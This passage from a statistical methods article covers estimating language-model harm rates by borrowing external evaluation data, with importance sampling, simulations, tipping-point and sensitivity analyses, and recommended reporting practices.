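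On three kinds of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 responses per run, this method's average estimate was off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell's method. But the true rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%, high enough for ordinary sampling to work. In the two more common categories, the estimates varied between runs by about 20% of the true rate, while 1,024 ordinary responses would vary by 16% to 19%. The method was clearly better only in the rarest category, where the variation was 27%, compared with 62% for ordinary sampling. For toxic stories with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best version needed roughly half as many samples as ordinary sampling.

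The third method has a practical advantage if the definition of harm changes. An unsafe version built for one definition may rarely produce the responses that count as harmful only under a broader definition. When Liu, Didier and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the old samples, the error of Angell's method rose from 3% to 58%. Their own method, with its better sorting rules, had an error of less than 3% at the lowered thresholds.

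All three methods estimate the probability of harm for one prompt at a time, whereas the harm rate is an average over the target distribution. If every prompt has a 0.1% chance of producing harm, an evaluator could measure the rate well by applying importance sampling to the 100 internal prompts. The rate is also 0.1% if one prompt in a thousand always produces harm and the rest never do, but then there is about a 90% chance that the internal sample contains no harmful prompts, and sampling more responses to the prompts it does contain won't reveal the harm.

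Real models seem to fall somewhere in between, with large differences between prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each request. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the worst rewording. They then accurately predicted the worst case among 70% of the rewordings from estimates for the other 30%. However, a random split leaves rewordings of almost every request in both parts, so this tests predictions for new wordings more than for new requests.

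The judge's false positives matter even more here than at a 5% harm rate. If the true probability of harm is 1 in 10,000 and the judge wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000, any of these methods will give an estimate of about 11 in 10,000.

For short text prompts, sampling 500 responses to each of 100 internal prompts is manageable, since an automated judge can score the resulting 50,000 responses. Building an unsafe version requires the model's weights, so an outside evaluator would need the developer's help. A simpler form of the third method sorts fragments only by their harm scores and requires only that the evaluator can have the model continue a partial response, but its errors in the Llama tests were larger, at 32% to 61%.

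The methods are much less practical for long agent tasks, where borrowing looked most attractive. At $30 a run, 500 runs of each of 100 tasks would cost $1.5 million. Each word the model writes also multiplies the run's weight p/q by another ratio, so over a log of many thousands of words a few runs could easily dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues outline how importance sampling could cover reasoning models and longer conversations, but they tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

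## Testing and reporting a borrowed estimate

Anyone defending or judging a borrowed estimate needs to know whether it would still hold if the internal and external results differed modestly. The checks below use the running example (5 harmful responses in 100 internally and 50 in 1,000 externally) with a stricter limit of 7%. A model passes if the upper end of its 95% interval is below the limit.

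### Choices to make before the internal results

An evaluator who picks external data after seeing the outcomes can get a misleading answer even if they are honest. Suppose five external sets of 1,000 results each have a true harm rate of 5%. The lowest observed rate will be 4.2% on average, purely by chance. If the true rates also vary between sets, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the lowest observed rate will be about 2.5 points below the average.

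It is safer to work in this order:

1. Fill in the estimand form, and write down the limit, the type of interval and the rule for passing a model.
2. Write criteria for including external sets, search for sets, and record every one found, with a reason for each exclusion.
3. Fix the screens, including the judge's settings, the number of responses that people will label, the size of any bridging sample, and the results that would rule a set out.
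4. Choose the borrowing method and all its settings.
5. Simulate the whole procedure, and revise it if it passes too many unsafe models.
6. Date the plan, give a copy to someone outside the team, and only then score the internal responses.

The FDA's 2023 draft guidance on external controls recommends much the same order. Companies should choose the external control group and the analysis before the trial starts and without seeing the external outcomes. The agency makes an exception for feasibility checks, such as counting missing values. It also recommends audit trails that record who had access to the data and which analyses they ran.

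Evaluators can rarely stay blind to results on public benchmarks, because anyone can look up the scores of well-known models. They can instead write selection criteria based only on the prompts, the judge and the test conditions, and then include every set that meets them.

### Simulating the procedure

A simulation shows how a procedure behaves when the evaluator knows the true rates. The evaluator chooses an internal rate θ and a rate difference δ, draws internal verdicts at rate θ and external ones at θ + δ, and runs the entire procedure, including any selection or weighting. For the running example, a reasonable specification would be:

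- 100 internal and 1,000 external results;
- internal rates from 3% to 10%, including 7% and values just above it;
- values of δ from −5 to +5 points, in steps of one point or less;
- 10,000 repetitions of each combination, which give a 5% error rate a standard error of 0.2 points.

The simulation has to draw whole templates if the external prompts come from templates, and it has to include any mistakes the judge makes.

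Each combination gives the estimate's bias and mean squared error, the interval's coverage, and the share of repetitions in which the model passes. A pass is an error if θ is at or above the limit.

The table gives these outputs for simple pooling when the model's harm rate is 8%, a rate at which the model should fail. The evaluator can calculate them directly because the rule is so simple. The figures here use a normal approximation for the pooled interval.

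| External rate | δ (points) | Bias (points) | Typical error (points) | Coverage | Unsafe model passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 95% | Under 1% |
| 7% | −1 | −0.9 | 1.2 | 77% | 3% |
| 6% | −2 | −1.8 | 2.0 | 33% | 25% |
| 5% | −3 | −2.7 | 2.8 | 4% | 73% |
| 4% | −4 | −3.6 | 3.7 | 0% | 98% |

Using the internal results alone gives a typical error of 2.7 points and passes this model 0.2% of the time. With a difference of 2 points, pooling gives a more accurate estimate but passes the unsafe model a quarter of the time. An evaluator who judged the procedure by mean squared error alone would choose pooling and overlook the higher pass rate.

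Pooling is tempting because the internal evaluation is strict. With only 100 prompts, it passes a model with a 5% harm rate 4% of the time, compared with 85% after pooling with a matching external set.

Once the external results are known, the evaluator should repeat the simulation with those results fixed. With 50 harmful external responses, a model passes under pooling if at most 12 of its 100 internal responses are harmful. A model with a true harmful rate of 8% then passes 94% of the time, and one with a rate of 10% passes 80% of the time.

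In its 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian methods, the FDA asks companies to run simulations that cover every plausible degree of conflict between old and new data, and to compare a complex design with simpler ones. It distinguishes the prior used in the final analysis from "design priors", the distributions a simulation draws its true values from. Some design priors should be pessimistic.

A design prior also lets the evaluator calculate how often a pass is correct. Suppose the external results come from the previous version of a model, which had a 5% harm rate, and that retraining leaves half of all new versions at 5% and raises the other half to 8%. A test that pools the external and new results passes 85% of the versions at 5% and 73% of those at 8%, so 46% of the models that pass are above the limit.

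### When the two kinds of error have different costs

An estimate that is 3 points too low adds as much to mean squared error as one that is 3 points too high. If a model's true rate is 8% and the external rate is 5%, the typical error after pooling is 2.8 points, and the unsafe model usually passes. The typical error is the same if the true rate is 5% and the external rate is 8%, but in that case a safe model almost always fails.

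The first mistake exposes users to harm, and the developer may be unable to undo it, especially after publishing the model's weights. The second delays a release and may lead the developer to make the model refuse too many requests, but more internal testing can usually correct it.

The FDA's 2026 draft suggests choosing the decision with the lowest expected "loss", which is also the reasoning behind Kaur's release rule for clean results. If passing an unsafe model is L times as bad as failing a safe one, and P is the probability that the harm rate is above the limit, the model should pass only if

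$$P<\frac{1}{1+L}.$$

With a flat prior, the internal results alone give P = 28%, so passing the model makes sense only if L is below about 2.5. Simple pooling gives P = 0.4%, which would justify a pass for any L up to about 250. If the true internal rate is 0.8 points above the external one, P rises to about 4%, and a pass is justified only for L up to about 22.

The best single number to report also depends on how much worse it is to understate the rate than to overstate it. If each point of understatement is nine times as bad as a point of overstatement, the best choice is the rate that the evaluator believes has a 90% chance of being at least as high as the true rate. That is 9.0% from the internal results and 5.9% after pooling.

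When the external results describe a baseline, the more dangerous error is overestimating the harm rate rather than underestimating it. If borrowing makes the old model's harm rate look too high, the new model will look like an improvement even if it isn't. An evaluator should therefore decide which error is worse for the decision being made and report how often the procedure produces it.

### How large a mismatch would change the conclusion

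A tipping-point analysis finds the smallest mismatch that would overturn a conclusion. Zhu and colleagues do this for a treatment effect by subtracting an assumed bias from the estimate and finding the smallest bias at which the shifted interval includes zero. The same analysis can be applied to a harm rate by using the maximum acceptable rate instead of zero.

In the running example, the pooled estimate is 5% and its upper limit is about 6.3%, so the model passes. The internal upper limit is about 11%, so without borrowing the model fails. Now suppose the true internal rate is d points above the external one. Because the external results have 10/11 of the weight, the pooled estimate is too low by 10/11 of d, and the corrected upper limit in percentage points is

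$$U(d)=6.3+\frac{10}{11}\,d.$$

This reaches 7 when d is about 0.8, or δ = −0.8 in the notation used so far. The exact interval has a slightly higher upper limit, 6.5%, which would lower the tipping point to about 0.6 points.

A difference of 0.8 points equals only eight more harmful verdicts among the 1,000 external results, while changing the judge in the rescoring example added 43. If the judge's false-positive rate were 0.84 points higher on the internal set, that alone would create a gap of this size in the observed rates.

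The 95% interval for the difference between the two samples is ±4.5 points, so comparing them can't rule out a difference of this size. Even with an unlimited number of internal prompts, the interval would be ±1.4 points, because the external rate has its own random error. Measuring a change of 0.8 points with a bridging sample would take about 3,000 prompts even in the more favourable case, three times as many as the external set contains.

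Giving the external results less weight doesn't make the conclusion more secure. If each one counts as half an internal result, the upper limit is 6.7% and the tipping point falls to 0.3 points. The lower weight reduces the effect of a mismatch, but it also widens the interval, which leaves less room below the passing threshold. If each one counts as a quarter, the upper limit is 7.3% and the model fails even without a mismatch. The model passes only if the external set counts as at least 360 internal prompts. But if the rates differ by one point, 1,000 external results are worth only 322 internal prompts, even with the ideal weight.

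### Eight checks on one conclusion

A tipping-point analysis tests only one way a conclusion could fail. *A Practical Framework for Sensitivity Analysis in Externally Controlled Trials* (Gu, Guo and Zhang, 2026) groups eight kinds of check under three questions, or "pillars".

Statisticians check three things about a borrowed estimate. To see whether the borrowing was appropriate, they check how well the model fits each source, then leave out one source at a time to see whether any of them dominates. To see whether borrowing added anything, they run an analysis that doesn't borrow and calculate an effective sample size for each source. To see whether the conclusion is robust, they vary the strength of borrowing, shift the external data to find the tipping point where the conclusion changes, try another borrowing method, and change the model for the outcome.

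In their case study, Gu and colleagues used simulated data, modelled on a real regulatory submission, to test whether Asian and non-Asian patients responded alike to a treatment. They measured response by the proportional change in a biomarker. A global study had 90 non-Asian patients and 10 Asian patients. They added 50 Asian patients from a regional study, along with published averages for two more Asian groups, of 60 and 40 patients. They took an interval that included zero as support for a similar response.

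| Analysis | Difference in immediate response | 95% interval | Includes zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources at full weight | −0.024 | −0.059 to 0.013 | Yes |
| Both publications at a quarter of the weight | −0.036 | −0.085 to 0.007 | Yes |
| Without the second publication | −0.043 | −0.081 to −0.008 | No |
| Without either publication | −0.064 | −0.173 to −0.001 | No |
| Second publication's values lowered by 0.05 | −0.041 | −0.083 to −0.002 | No |

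The conclusion also held under two other borrowing methods, a commensurate prior and a robust MAP prior. Gu and colleagues therefore call the conclusion robust to how the analysis weights and models the evidence, but dependent on the second publication.

The first half of that verdict is too generous. They tried weights from 1 down to 0.25, but leaving out both publications is the same as giving them a weight of 0, and the conclusion fails there. The tipping point may also be a shift smaller than 0.05, the smallest they tried. The second publication's averages already differed from the fitted model by up to 0.031. An interval that includes zero is also weak support for similarity, since a very small study would nearly always produce one.

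The first publication had an effective sample size of about 46 patients at six months but only one at twelve months, because its data stopped at 168 days. A single total would have hidden this difference. Similarly, an external evaluation set with many fraud prompts and few cybercrime prompts can look valuable overall while adding almost nothing to the estimate for cybercrime.

Gu and colleagues set no thresholds for a good result, and warn that their checks can establish only statistical compatibility. They also expect that yes-or-no outcomes and single external sources will require some adaptation. The running example has only one external set, so leaving it out is the same as not borrowing, and two of the eight checks become one.

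| Check | Result in the running example | Passes 7% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | Observed difference of 0, with an interval of ±4.5 points | Not applicable |
| No borrowing | Upper limit of 11.3% | No |
| Effective number of borrowed prompts, simple pooling | 1,000 if the rates match, 277 if they differ by 1 point, −40 if they differ by 3 | Not applicable |
| Half weight | Upper limit of 6.7% | Yes |
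| Quarter weight | Upper limit of 7.3% | No |
| Internal rate 0.8 points above external | Upper limit of 7.0% | No |
| Robust mixture prior, starting weight of 0.5 | Upper limit of 6.8% | Yes |
| Hierarchical model, spread of 1 point | Upper limit of 7.5% | No |
| External results from 50 templates, worth 100 independent results | Upper limit of 8.0% | No |

The model passes only under methods that assume the rates are very close or treat the equal observed rates as strong evidence of this. An evaluator who reported only the half-weight and mixture-prior results could make the conclusion look robust.

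### Assumptions that both evaluations share

None of these checks can reveal a mistake that affects the internal and external evaluations equally. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) examines an experiment by Bean and colleagues that exposed such a mistake. Language models identified medical conditions correctly 95% of the time when they received complete information in a single prompt. People who used the same kind of model as an assistant identified them correctly 34% of the time, no better than people without an assistant.

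Raman and colleagues split the 61-point gap by dropping the benchmark's assumptions one after another. Accuracy fell from 95% to 83% when patients' own prompts replaced doctors' prompts, then to 64% when conversations replaced single prompts. They attribute these 31 points to "task assumptions", which an evaluator can test with conversation data, and the remaining 30 to "outcome assumptions", such as the assumption that users will act on the model's answer. Testing outcome assumptions requires experiments with real users.

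The split is only a rough guide. Raman and colleagues obtained the last 30 points by subtraction, so that figure includes anything else that differed between the benchmark and the experiment. They also point out that each assumption's share depends on the order in which the evaluator changes them. Suppose a model's harm rate is 5% in a standard test, 10% with role-play, 15% without safeguards and 40% with both changes. Role-play accounts for 5 points if the evaluator adds it first and 25 points if second, though the total increase is 35 points either way.

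The size of the gap also depends on the outcome measured. In the same experiment, the models' accuracy in choosing what a patient should do next, such as going to hospital, fell only from 56% to 44%.

For a safety evaluation, the corresponding outcome assumption is that a response the judge marks as harmful would help someone do harm. Both sets of results may depend on this assumption, and borrowing narrows the interval without testing it. The report should therefore describe the estimate as a harm rate under the test's conditions, and list the assumptions needed to treat it as a rate of harm in use. Raman and colleagues propose a "BenchmarkCard" for this purpose. The benchmark's designers record how they built the benchmark, and each user then notes which of its assumptions hold in their own setting.

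### What the report should contain

Most of what the FDA wants from companies that borrow data would also help the reader of a safety evaluation. Under its 2026 draft, companies should describe every source, including those they excluded, and report results under different degrees of borrowing. They should also discuss evidence against their product and supply enough code and settings for others to reproduce the analysis. Under the 2023 draft, assessors should judge outcomes the same way in both groups, if possible without knowing who received the treatment, and companies should examine missing data. In the running example, the conclusion would change if eight external runs had crashed before anyone could judge them and all eight would have been harmful.

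Other parts of the guidance transfer less well. The 2023 draft doesn't cover hybrid trials, the closest parallel to an evaluator with 100 internal prompts. The 2026 draft advises against using type I error to measure how much a trial borrows, partly because borrowing already assumes that the earlier data are relevant. It also allows a company and the agency to agree that a trial which borrows data may exceed the usual limit on type I error. The agency has no stake in the product. A developer that evaluates its own model has no equivalent regulator to agree with, so its report should always state how often an unsafe model would pass.

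A report on a borrowed estimate should contain at least the following:

- **Both estimates**, the internal-only one beside the borrowed one, with their intervals.
- **The effective number of borrowed prompts**, for a range of rate differences and, as Ohigashi and colleagues advise, source by source if possible.
- **Every external set considered**, with the reason for each exclusion and the set's harm rate if the evaluator knows it.
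- **The smallest rate difference that changes the conclusion**, here 0.8 points, together with any evidence that the real difference is smaller.
- **The simulation results**, including how often a model above the limit passes.
- **The dated plan**, with a reason for every later change.
- **The results for individual prompts**, or an arrangement for an outside reviewer to inspect them if they are too dangerous to publish.

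In the running example, the evaluator would tell a decision-maker that the internal evaluation doesn't show that the harm rate is below 7%, and that the pooled result shows this only if the internal rate is less than 0.8 points above the external one. The evaluator would add that they have no evidence precise enough to establish that the gap is that small.

### Signs of a bad analysis

Some faults are visible without access to the data:

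- The report gives the borrowed estimate but not the internal one.
- It treats a non-significant difference as proof that the rates match.
- The excluded sets have the highest harm rates. If an evaluator drops three of six sets for reasons unrelated to harm, there is only a one in 20 chance that they are the three with the highest rates.
- The interval is much shorter than the internal one, but the report states no limit on the rate difference.
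- The sensitivity analyses vary the weight of the external data but stop before zero.
- The evaluator claims that fixed external data made a one-sided test of a single harm rate more powerful without letting more unsafe models pass, which Kopp-Schneider and colleagues proved impossible.
- The external sets, the judge's instructions or the borrowing method changed after someone had seen the internal results, and the report doesn't give the result under the original plan.
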